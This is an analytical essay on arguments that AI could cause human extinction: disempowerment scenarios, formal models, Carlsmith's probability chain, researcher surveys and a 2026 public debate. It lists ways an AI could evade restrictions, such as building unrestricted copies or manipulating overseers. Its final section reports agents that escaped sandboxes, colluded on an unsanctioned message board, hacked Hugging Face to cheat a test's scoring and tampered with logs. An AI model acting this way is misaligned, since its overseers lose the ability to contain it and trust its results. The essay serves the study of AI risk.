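The unintended scenario is closest to Kulveit's argument. In it, AI handles business correspondence by 2026, and from 2027 humanoid robots spread until they make up perhaps 2% of the humanoid figures on big-city streets. Some countries give the robots legal rights, and by 2030 robots do nearly all the work and outnumber human voters. Landowners replace crops with solar panels, and most of the remaining people starve.

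The scenario's dates look too early. For robots to make up 2% of a city of eight million, the city would need about 160,000 of them, or more than nine years of the world's humanoid production at roughly 17,000 a year. A later date would fix that, but the story is also inconsistent. Critch and Tsimerman introduce it as one in which all humans die, yet at the end only "most remaining humans" have. It is also meant to involve no murderous intent, but when people rebel, the machines deliberately kill them "as pests".

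### From powerless to dead

Kulveit and colleagues say only that disempowerment "could plausibly" lead to extinction. They distinguish a mild form, in which people stay rich but no longer decide anything important, from a severe one, in which they struggle to get food. They compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, which are powerless but alive, like Hinton's chickens. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long.

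In the proposed economic route, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and materials, so necessities become too expensive and suppliers stop producing them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar chain, in which widespread AI leads to job losses and people can't afford to survive.

Economic growth might make it easier to pay for keeping everyone alive. Supporting eight billion people at $1,000 each a year would cost $8 trillion, about 7% of what the world now produces. If the economy grew a hundredfold and prices stayed the same, the cost would fall to 0.07% of output. But prices might rise, because nobody can manufacture more land. If necessities became more expensive as fast as the economy grew, the cost would still be 7% of output, and somebody would have to be willing to pay it.

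High food prices kill only people who have to buy their food and can't afford it. If 1% of humanity owned enough shares to keep eating, 80 million people would survive. Hundreds of millions of farmers also grow much of what they eat, and a rise in wheat prices doesn't starve them. Starving them would require taking their land, by force if they refused to leave. The economic route could therefore cause famine on an enormous scale, but it can't easily kill everyone without violence, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

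Humanity could also die out because people stopped having children, perhaps because they preferred AI companions. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave this out, since it is slower than killing. If each generation were half the size of the last, eight billion people would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to fall to one. Long before then, groups that still had large families would make up most of the population, and the decline would probably stop.

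Damage to the planet is a more serious possibility, because it would harm both farmers and shareholders. The RAND team found that industrial gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but couldn't see how an AI would hide the production. If people had already lost control, the AI wouldn't need to hide it, because they could see the gases accumulating and still be unable to close the factories.

Waste heat alone might cause human extinction, even if machines released no gases. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. If machines used a thousand times as much and got it from fusion, the heat would come to about 40 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that thousandfold increase in ten years. This could happen without any intent to kill people, and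 remote islands would offer no protection.

This comes closer than the famine stories to explaining how disempowerment would lead to extinction, but it requires far more growth than the rest of Kulveit and colleagues' argument does. Computers also work badly when they are hot, so whoever or whatever ran such an economy would have reason to limit the heat or move the machines into space. Whether that happened in time to save us would depend on how much more heat the machines could tolerate than people can, and on whether anyone with power still cared about human survival.

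## Attempts to turn the argument into a model or a probability

A model could help estimate how much heat people could survive and how fast a machine economy could produce it. The assumptions in a good model are explicit, so a critic can attack a particular one. In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that nobody had built a model of AI extinction. According to the podcast's summary, which Cowen (2023) shared on his blog in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, people worried about AI extinction needed a more convincing case.

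### Cowen's demand

Cowen asked well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model" of how the world would end, and he concluded that about twenty years of serious discussion had not produced one. In a passage quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he said that with Covid and climate change, people can look at the models, decide whether they like them, and test them against data. He accepts that AI will be powerful, and the Cato Institute names him among the signatories of a statement that it may become radically more powerful within ten years.

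Models of some parts of the story existed. Ajeya Cotra had modelled when there might be enough computing power to train AI that transforms the economy, and Tom Davidson had modelled how quickly AI might then improve. But both models covered only the first of the six links to extinction, while Cowen had asked about extinction itself.

A textbook model of epidemics shows what he wanted for a later link. Suppose each early case infects *R* other people, everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour. The share of people who escape infection, *s*, then satisfies

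*s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*)).

If *R* is 3, about 6% of people escape infection, or 480 million. If *R* is 15, which is typical of measles, about three in ten million escape, or roughly 2,400 people. The model is much too simple, because in it a remote islander is as likely to catch the disease as a commuter in Tokyo. But a critic can see which assumption to dispute and work out whether correcting it leaves more or fewer survivors.

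One person who took up Cowen's challenge built a small model of AI risk. In it, alignment improves at first, then worsens rapidly once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee it. Cowen agreed with the modeller that the model was cool but not evidence. That seems right, since the modeller chose how deception and oversight would behave. Another commenter thought that any mathematics at this stage was "pretense of knowledge".

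### Uncertainty and safety

Cowen's demand for a model seems inconsistent with an essay he had published that March. In it, he argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many and concluded that we should go ahead with AI. If the future is that unpredictable, a model of how the world ends would be of little use, and the people he challenged in May could hardly have satisfied him.

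Alexander answered the essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy, as he defines it, is to infer that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Suppose astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that wouldn't make us safe. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or kill us, and listing a hundred such possibilities wouldn't show that the chance of being killed is 1%.

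Past frequencies are no more reliable as a guide, because people can choose what to count. Alexander notes that humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. He also counts about a dozen times when a species of early human gave rise to a cleverer one that wiped it out, which suggests a risk of about 100%. The second count is doubtful, since nobody knows that *Homo erectus* wiped out *Homo habilis*, and the two seem to have lived in the same part of Africa for several hundred thousand years. But he was only showing how easily anyone can find a comparison to suit their view, and the arguments from gorillas, chimpanzees and chickens have the same problem.

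Alexander estimated the chance of extinction at 33% and complained that Cowen offered no number. He also wrote that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will leave everyone alive but powerless" and "people will stay in charge" can't each have a 50% chance, because only one of them can be true. Counting what the aliens might do has the same problem. Ignorance doesn't justify either a low estimate of the danger, as Alexander says, or a high one.

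### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would have to contain to help settle the argument. They start from Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a hospital that has to shorten its waiting list can treat patients faster or make the list harder to join. Their Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is the hypothesis that virtually any goal we could specify, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity".

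Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether this is true. They call it a weak version because it applies only to an AI that can optimise without limit, so a person can accept it and still think no real AI will come close to that. A stronger version would need an estimate of how much optimisation is enough to kill us.

The argument they examine has four steps:

1. We can't specify our values exactly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to express in terms of physics.
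2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart, since almost anything can serve as a resource.
3. People depend on those surroundings, so an AI that goes far enough will kill them.
4. Restrictions on the AI will fail, because the world offers so many ways round them.

They illustrate the last step with a powerful robot whose owners have told it to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could offer to put a human in charge of the Earth in return for help. It could build a second robot, which nobody has told to stay inside, or damage its own cameras so that it can't see the chalk. It might also find a way to manipulate its overseer that nobody has thought of. Any one of these would be enough for the last step, but the argument needs all four steps.

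### What a model would have to contain

A model can't settle a dispute if it leaves out the thing in dispute. If Alice has built a rocket and Bob says it will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still won't show who is right, however well it describes the engine. Kovarik and colleagues apply this test to the argument about AI and find five conditions that a model must meet to be informative.

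| The model must | An example that fails |
|---|---|
| Try to describe the real situation fairly accurately | Chess, as a model of a war between medieval kingdoms |
| Build what people care about out of simpler parts | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| Let the AI change or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre full of inert objects |
| Include outcomes that represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a part of the universe without humans |
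| Include at least one way round restrictions: other agents, copies of the AI, restrictions it can tamper with, or effects its designer didn't know about | A model of the Earth built in the game *Minecraft* |

A model can easily prove extinction while failing most of these conditions. Imagine a world with 100 units of resources, which go either to machines (*m*) or to food (*f*), so *m* + *f* = 100. An AI that wants as many machines as possible chooses *m* = 100, which leaves *f* = 0, and everyone starves.

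The proof is valid and the model does include extinction, but we learn almost nothing from it. The numbers don't describe any real economy. "Food" is a ready-made label, so the model skips the difficulty of specifying what people need. The AI also can't get around a restriction. If we add a rule that *m* can't exceed 60, the AI obeys it forever and everybody eats, so whether people survive depends only on whether we included the rule.

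Existing software doesn't provide a much better example. In *Coast Runners*, a boat-racing video game, an AI learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. Researchers often use this to illustrate a badly chosen goal, and the AI's behaviour did surprise its designers. But the worst it could do was crash a simulated boat, so the example doesn't show how an AI could cause human extinction.

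A model that met all five conditions would still have to be simple enough to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues want an outstanding team of experts to be able to find strategies for the AI and prove that they are close to the best possible. This can be done for some forms of poker. The real world, or a perfect simulation of it, would meet the five conditions but is far too complex to analyse this way. Each condition makes the analysis harder. Once the AI can take anything apart, copy itself and deal with people who react to what it does, it has far too many possible strategies for anyone to check.

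Experiments, the alternative to theory, may require increasingly powerful AI, which is dangerous if the risk is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

If they are right, sceptics can't treat the lack of a formal model as good evidence that we are safe, because nobody would have one even if the danger were real. That considerably weakens Cowen's demand. But believers can't claim to have demonstrated that a powerful AI would kill everyone, and MIRI's figure of more than 90% has to rest on informal judgement about steps that nobody knows how to check. The charge of unfalsifiability also becomes harder to dismiss.

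Kovarik and colleagues make a good case that an adequate model would be complicated, but they haven't proved that one is impossible. They accept that a model too complex to solve could still be useful for experiments. Weather forecasters can't solve the equations of the atmosphere exactly, but they still run simulations and compare them with the next day's weather, although nobody could check a simulated extinction that way.

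They also suggest dividing the problem into parts that are simple enough to study separately. The epidemic formula is one such part, since it concerns only how many people a disease would reach, and epidemiologists can test it on ordinary diseases. The analysis of the five conditions also covers only accidents with an AI that pursues its own goals, so it gives no direct reason to think that someone's deliberate use of an obedient AI would be just as hard to model.

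### Carlsmith's six premises

Without an adequate model, a person can still estimate the probability of each premise by judgement and multiply the results. Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in April 2021. He estimated each probability assuming that the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
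|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes plans and understands the world | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such AI | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
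| This goes so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and a summary called *AI Probability Trees* notes that he no longer fully endorses the original figures. He didn't need to change his mind very much about any single premise. If we increase each of the first five estimates by about 15%, for example from 65% to 75% and from 40% to 46%, the total doubles.

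Neither total is a probability of extinction. Carlsmith's chain ends with permanent disempowerment, and the sixth premise is a judgement about how bad that would be. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* defines an existential risk as one that could destroy the entire future, which people could lose while still alive. The first five premises give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment. If everyone then had an even chance of dying together, the risk of extinction would be 2.7%, and if that chance were one in ten, the risk would be about 0.5%. The calculation leaves out the fifth and sixth links, which matter most to anyone asking how AI would kill us.

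The calculation helps people find which premises they disagree about, but it doesn't show who is right. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review the report and estimate the probability of each premise. Some reached an overall probability far below 1%, and others reached one above 50%.

### Why steps lower a probability and routes raise it

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Adding details to a story therefore can't make it more probable, because each detail is another thing that has to happen, even though detailed stories often feel more believable than vague ones. *AI 2027* would be less probable if it required the committee to vote exactly 6–4 to continue than if it required a vote to continue by any margin.

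Even professional forecasters get this wrong. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its scenario required the same break in relations plus an invasion.

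Pinker's complaint about dubious assumptions relies on the same rule. Pinker says in the passage Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution that the reasoning "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain". Cowen wrote that his own view was not far from Pinker's.

Extra routes have the opposite effect. If there are *n* independent routes to a disaster and each has probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them happens is

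1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

One reader who mentioned Carlsmith's report in reply to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* was unhappy that it was conjunctive, because separate routes to catastrophe add to the total risk. If five independent routes each have a 5% probability, the probability of at least one happening is about 23%. Carlsmith's figure covers only the scenarios in which all six of his premises hold. It leaves out, for example, a cult that uses an obedient AI to make a virus, so the total risk from AI must be at least as high as his figure.

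However, routes are rarely independent. Suppose all five require a very capable AI that nobody can control, and the chance of that is 20%. If each route would then have a 25% chance of succeeding, it still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁵), or about 15%, and adding more routes with the same requirement cannot raise it above 20%.

Yudkowsky argues that dividing a claim into steps makes the estimated probability too low, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump roughly an even chance of clearing each one and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher.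 People often forget to make that adjustment, even when they say their estimates are conditional.

They are also reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the chance of all six happening is 74%. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't get a total above 26%, however strong the evidence. Carlsmith did give one premise 95%, but that doesn't show that his other estimates were high enough. An early reader was struck that his 5% chance of disaster meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070.

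This is a reasonable criticism of how people use the method, but the product is still correct if the probabilities are. Listing separate routes to an outcome creates the opposite bias and raises the estimate. In another experiment, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people what share of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. People who estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. Someone can therefore get a frightening number by listing many routes to extinction, or a reassuring one by dividing each route into many steps. It helps to estimate the overall probability directly as well, and to find out why it differs from the calculated one.

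### What AI researchers say

Surveys collect the judgements of many researchers instead of relying on one person's. When Alexander gave his 33%, he noted that a survey by Katja Grace suggested a median of 5–10% among AI researchers. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, ran a larger round in autumn 2023. It invited people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part.

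Researchers in the survey each received, at random, one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause this outcome | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16% |
| Future advances in AI, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

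The means are much higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high answers. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so concern about it is common among AI researchers.

But the question combines extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell how many respondents expect anyone to die. It also leaves out how the outcome would happen. A researcher who fears an engineered virus and one who fears a gradual loss of political influence could both answer 10%.

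Answers to the third version of the question show the same flaw that Tversky and Kahneman found. Losing control of AI is only one way advances in AI could lead to disaster, so it can't be more probable than disaster from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a mechanism seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

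The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates like these are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. For AI extinction, there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate a probability. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody has a record of successful forecasts about events of this kind.

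AI researchers have a mixed record on easier forecasting questions. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by around 2050. AI solved one in 2026, more than two decades earlier. Respondents also expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but not to be able to automate every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Anyone who trusts the researchers' 5% estimate should explain why they would be better at forecasting extinction, which they have had no practice doing.

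AI improved at mathematics faster than these researchers expected, which is a reason for more alarm about the first link. It has little bearing on whether a disease could reach every island, and most of them have no special knowledge of that. Even so, governments have to decide what to do about AI, and refusing to estimate a risk can easily have the same effect as estimating it at zero. The survey is useful evidence that the people who build AI don't consider the danger absurd, but the difference between 5% and 10% should be ignored.

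### What people leave unsaid

*Why They Disagree*, a study first posted in December 2025, looked at the reasoning behind such opinions rather than the numbers. It covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many prominent people on both sides. Two language models separately broke each guest's statements about AI risk into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared the results and produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

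Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and the rest were neutral. The study paired every pessimistic conclusion with every optimistic one from a different speaker, and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. It then looked for the premises on which the two speakers in each pair disagreed.

| Kind of premise | Share of the premises | Share of the underlying disagreements |
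|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks the danger is overstated, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and good AI systems to counter bad ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

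The two sides differ most in their causal claims, which supports the critics who ask for a mechanism. The guests also left nearly a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with about a tenth of their factual ones. The language models filled in whatever a speaker would need to assume for the argument to be coherent. That makes the arguments easier to compare, but a guest may never have had the missing step in mind.

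The study also groups similar arguments into a catalogue of mechanisms. In the most common pessimistic mechanism, described by twelve speakers, AI becomes vastly more capable than people and pursues its own goals, most of which leave no place for humans. It then "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity", causing extinction or catastrophic harm. The catalogue condenses what several people said, so it may have lost some detail. Still, this is meant to be the causal path, and it goes from the AI's goals to the outcome without mentioning a laboratory, a factory or a weapon. One optimist did discuss the later steps, arguing that an AI that still needed human infrastructure would die out if civilisation collapsed, and that some people would survive.

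Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with the language models' summaries, not with the original conversations, so they could not have caught a mistake in a summary. The researchers also didn't try to judge whether any of the arguments were sound, and a mechanism isn't more likely to work because twelve people repeat it.

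An earlier project, which brought worried experts and sceptics together for months of structured discussion, also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Knowing exactly where they disagreed did not bring them much closer together. By the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%.

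### A separate argument for every arrow

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki published a failure-mode analysis meant to stop people from skipping steps. Engineers use failure-mode analysis to work out how each part of a machine could fail and what would happen next. Sienicki and Sienicki borrow the idea without the engineers' scoring system. They draw possible paths from AI to disaster as a series of arrows, and insist that each arrow needs its own evidence or theory.

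One path begins when developers fail to align an AI. Tests then do not reveal the problem, restrictions do not contain the system, regulators do not prevent its use, and people fail to stop it once it is causing harm. For extinction, people's efforts to survive must also fail. These stages can occur in a different order, and some paths skip one.

Listing the barriers separately can make us overconfident, because they may fail for the same reason. If two safety checks each miss 10% of dangerous systems and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If both checks rely on the same faulty test, they miss the same systems, and 10% get past both. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore refuse to assume that safeguards are independent, or to treat the number of safeguards as a measure of safety.

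They also warn against judging a policy only by the share of catastrophes that humanity would survive. If there is a 9% chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives and a 1% chance of one that it doesn't, humanity survives 90% of the possible catastrophes. A policy that reduces those chances to 1% and 0.5% lowers that share to two-thirds, even though it halves the risk of extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki use a lot of notation, but they haven't built the model that Cowen asked for. They write the risk from a misaligned AI as a function of its capability, autonomy, access and several other things. As they acknowledge, they don't specify the function, so it makes no predictions that could be tested against data.

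They propose measuring smaller things instead: how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to act, how often people who detect it manage to stop it, and how well essential services recover after a specified disruption. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners was a measurement of this kind.

These questions are much easier to answer than "What is the probability that AI will kill everyone?", and a good answer could change a company's decision about releasing a model. But most of them concern the third and fourth links. A hospital can find out how long it could operate without its computers by switching them off for a day, and a city could run a similar test on its power supply. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that such results can't simply be scaled up to the whole world, because no undamaged region would be left to send food, engineers or spare parts.

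## The September 2026 warnings and the attack on Hugging Face

The demand for a mechanism reached a wider public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine's AI reporter complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

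An interviewer asked Coxon why his warning had spread when so many similar ones hadn't. Gizmodo reports that he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. A senior colleague's public agreement also helped. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Twelve days after Coxon's post, Alexander challenged Pinker to the debate that became their exchange of letters.

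### What they said would happen

Coxon predicted systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). In this list of abilities, Coxon covers the first of the six links to extinction and asserts part of the fourth, but doesn't say what the systems would do to people.

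Coxon went a little further on CNN. According to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, he described autonomous agents breaching critical infrastructure and producing biological weapons. That is the outlet's wording, and its direct quotes are about the speed of progress. He said current models are "not intelligent enough to outsmart us" to the point of extinction, but that AI might begin improving itself within a year or two.

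Hubinger gave the same reason for his estimate. According to Megyn Kelly's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), he thinks today's public models pose little danger, and worries mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable faster than its developers can follow. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned. If he is right, the first three links could follow one another quickly, because nobody would have time to check what goals the system had or to correct it. But he was describing how people might lose control, which could happen without anyone dying.

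Other employees joined in, and they didn't all mean the same thing. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but saw several ways AI could go badly, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Coxon told TMZ that there was a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years if the companies don't get things under control. The posts are good evidence that people inside the laboratories are frightened, but much weaker evidence of how people would die.

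Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific claim in an essay that September, about AI agents and the internet. It is easier to examine than "AI could kill us all", but what it describes falls far short of extinction. In the worst case, hostile agents would take over every connected computer in the world. That would give them money, information and a great deal of leverage, completing the third link and part of the fourth. But more than two billion people don't use the internet, and the agents would have a reason to keep it working because they would be running on it.

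The public had also started to ask about the later links. A reader of the computer scientist Cal Newport's blog was aggravated that the news stories "never describe HOW AI is going to kill us all". Another reader answered that a malevolent superintelligence could cut off electricity, water and telecommunications, after which food would run out and most people would starve within months. This mechanism is real and frightening, but by the reader's own account it would not kill everyone, and the survivors would probably include subsistence farmers. In early October the physicist Mano Singham was still asking the question in *How could AI kill everyone?* (Singham 2026).

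Paul Christiano, who wrote the essay about going out with a whimper, gave a more concrete answer in November. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He describes a scenario for this and argues that a system trained entirely in a data centre could still have abilities that leave people little chance of competing. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. His scenario is an AI takeover, which could bring down a government without killing its citizens.

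### The charge of marketing

Many people thought the warnings were advertising. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or a deliberate attempt to scare people. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and warning that a product might end the world can make the product sound very powerful.

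Coxon had a good answer, because he resigned two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving. That is easy to say for someone who still has the equity, but Coxon gave his up. Asked about the podcaster Scott Galloway's accusation that he was catastrophising, Coxon called it fair but insisted that he meant what he said.

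Coxon also had to explain why people would build something they think might kill them. In Grabien's transcript, *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, he says that executives are "completely genuine when they are begging to be regulated", but they don't trust their competitors to develop the technology safely, so each feels they have to get there first. This kind of race is familiar, which makes their behaviour believable. But that doesn't make the forecast any more accurate, because sincere people with inside knowledge have been wrong about their own technology before.

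The science writer Philip Ball makes a better version of the complaint, which doesn't assume that anyone is lying. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that reporters assumed the people who make the technology must know best and hardly examined where the claims came from. He thinks the right reply is to challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

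Ball is right about expertise for at least half of the chain. A pretraining researcher knows a lot about how fast models are improving, but has no special knowledge of the diseases and power grids on which the last two links depend. Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story is harder to accept, because he also mentions Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and MIRI, none of whom sold chatbots. The story could also be true regardless of where it came from, and someone who refuses to discuss probabilities still has to decide how much to worry.

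### Newport's narrower danger

Newport, who teaches at Georgetown University, wanted to know which machines the warnings were about. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that runs in a loop. The program gives a language model a goal and a description of the current situation, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents every day without trouble. OpenAI had recently scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no serious incidents.

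The systems that cause alarm have four further features. Somebody has given them hacking tools, removed the model's usual refusals, left out most of the checks on what they may do, and let them run unsupervised for days. Newport wants companies to stop making this kind of system more powerful, which he thinks would barely reduce their revenue. He also considers Gary Marcus's call for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products a good start. Reckless testing is a sufficient reason to support the boycott, even for people with no view on extinction.

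Newport's description is useful because it replaces "AI" with something a regulator could define. His remedy is more complicated. One of his readers replied that companies have to test agents in this configuration, because criminals and hostile states will use it whether or not the companies do. Customers also value agents largely because they can work alone for long periods. Companies could more easily remove the hacking tools and add the missing checks.

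A day later, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that making language models bigger won't be enough, and that recursive self-improvement is a science-fiction idea from the 1960s that lets people skip the technical details. The last claim has held up worst, because METR found acceleration at Anthropic two months later. That doesn't prove that self-improvement will run away, but the idea is no longer just science fiction.

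His forecast of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" doesn't depend on his scepticism about superintelligence. Hacking damages computers, and anyone who expects it to kill people on a large scale has to explain how it would.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for simulating large social and economic systems, asked for that connection in the language of risk analysis. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula:

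risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hazard is the probability that something dangerous happens. Exposure is the value of what it could destroy, and vulnerability is how easily the exposed things would be damaged. An earthquake in an empty desert is a hazard with no exposure, while an earthquake under a city of well-built towers has high exposure but low vulnerability.

In the warnings about extinction, the exposure is every human life from now on, which is clear enough. Benthall complains that the other two terms are unclear. "AI" is too vague to be a hazard, and even Newport's definition doesn't specify how long the agents run or how dangerous their tools are. If AI helps somebody design a supervirus, the direct hazard is the virus. Whether such a virus is possible and how many people it would kill are questions for biologists, and AI researchers haven't answered them.

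With the exposure fixed, Hubinger's 10% has to be the product of a hazard (the chance that AI attacks or escapes control) and a vulnerability (the chance that everyone dies if it does). Hubinger's post is consistent with very different values for the two, such as 50% and 20%, or 11% and 90%.

Benthall also argues that if a supervirus is feasible at all, people would eventually have made one without AI, perhaps a little later. Benthall concludes that anyone serious about the danger should put more effort into epidemiology, public health, and laws against making such viruses by any method.

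The advice is sensible, but the date can matter a great deal. Ten extra years might be enough to develop faster vaccines and better surveillance. AI could also change more than the date, by increasing the number of people able to make the virus from a few hundred specialists to anyone with a grudge. And the formula treats the hazard as something that doesn't respond to us, like a flood. A capable AI that wanted people dead would look for whatever we had failed to protect, so nobody could estimate the vulnerability without knowing something about the attacker.

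Benthall noticed that Hinton had used the chicken comparison again on the BBC that week, this time to argue that AI would dominate humanity to ensure its own survival. Benthall points out that this is a different exposure, because people can be dominated without being killed. To study it, he would look at how people have dominated one another in the past, how easily humans could sabotage the supply of energy and parts, and who would pay the AI's running costs. The running costs matter because an AI that nobody pays for stops running unless it can earn or steal the money.

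### What the agents did in July

In September, both sides kept bringing up an incident from that summer. OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. The company meant to keep each agent in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agents got out, found ways to communicate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for people to download.

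Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

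The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how a test they were taking was scored, so that they could do better on it. In a short summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agents worked out a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days on joint research into how to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs along the way.

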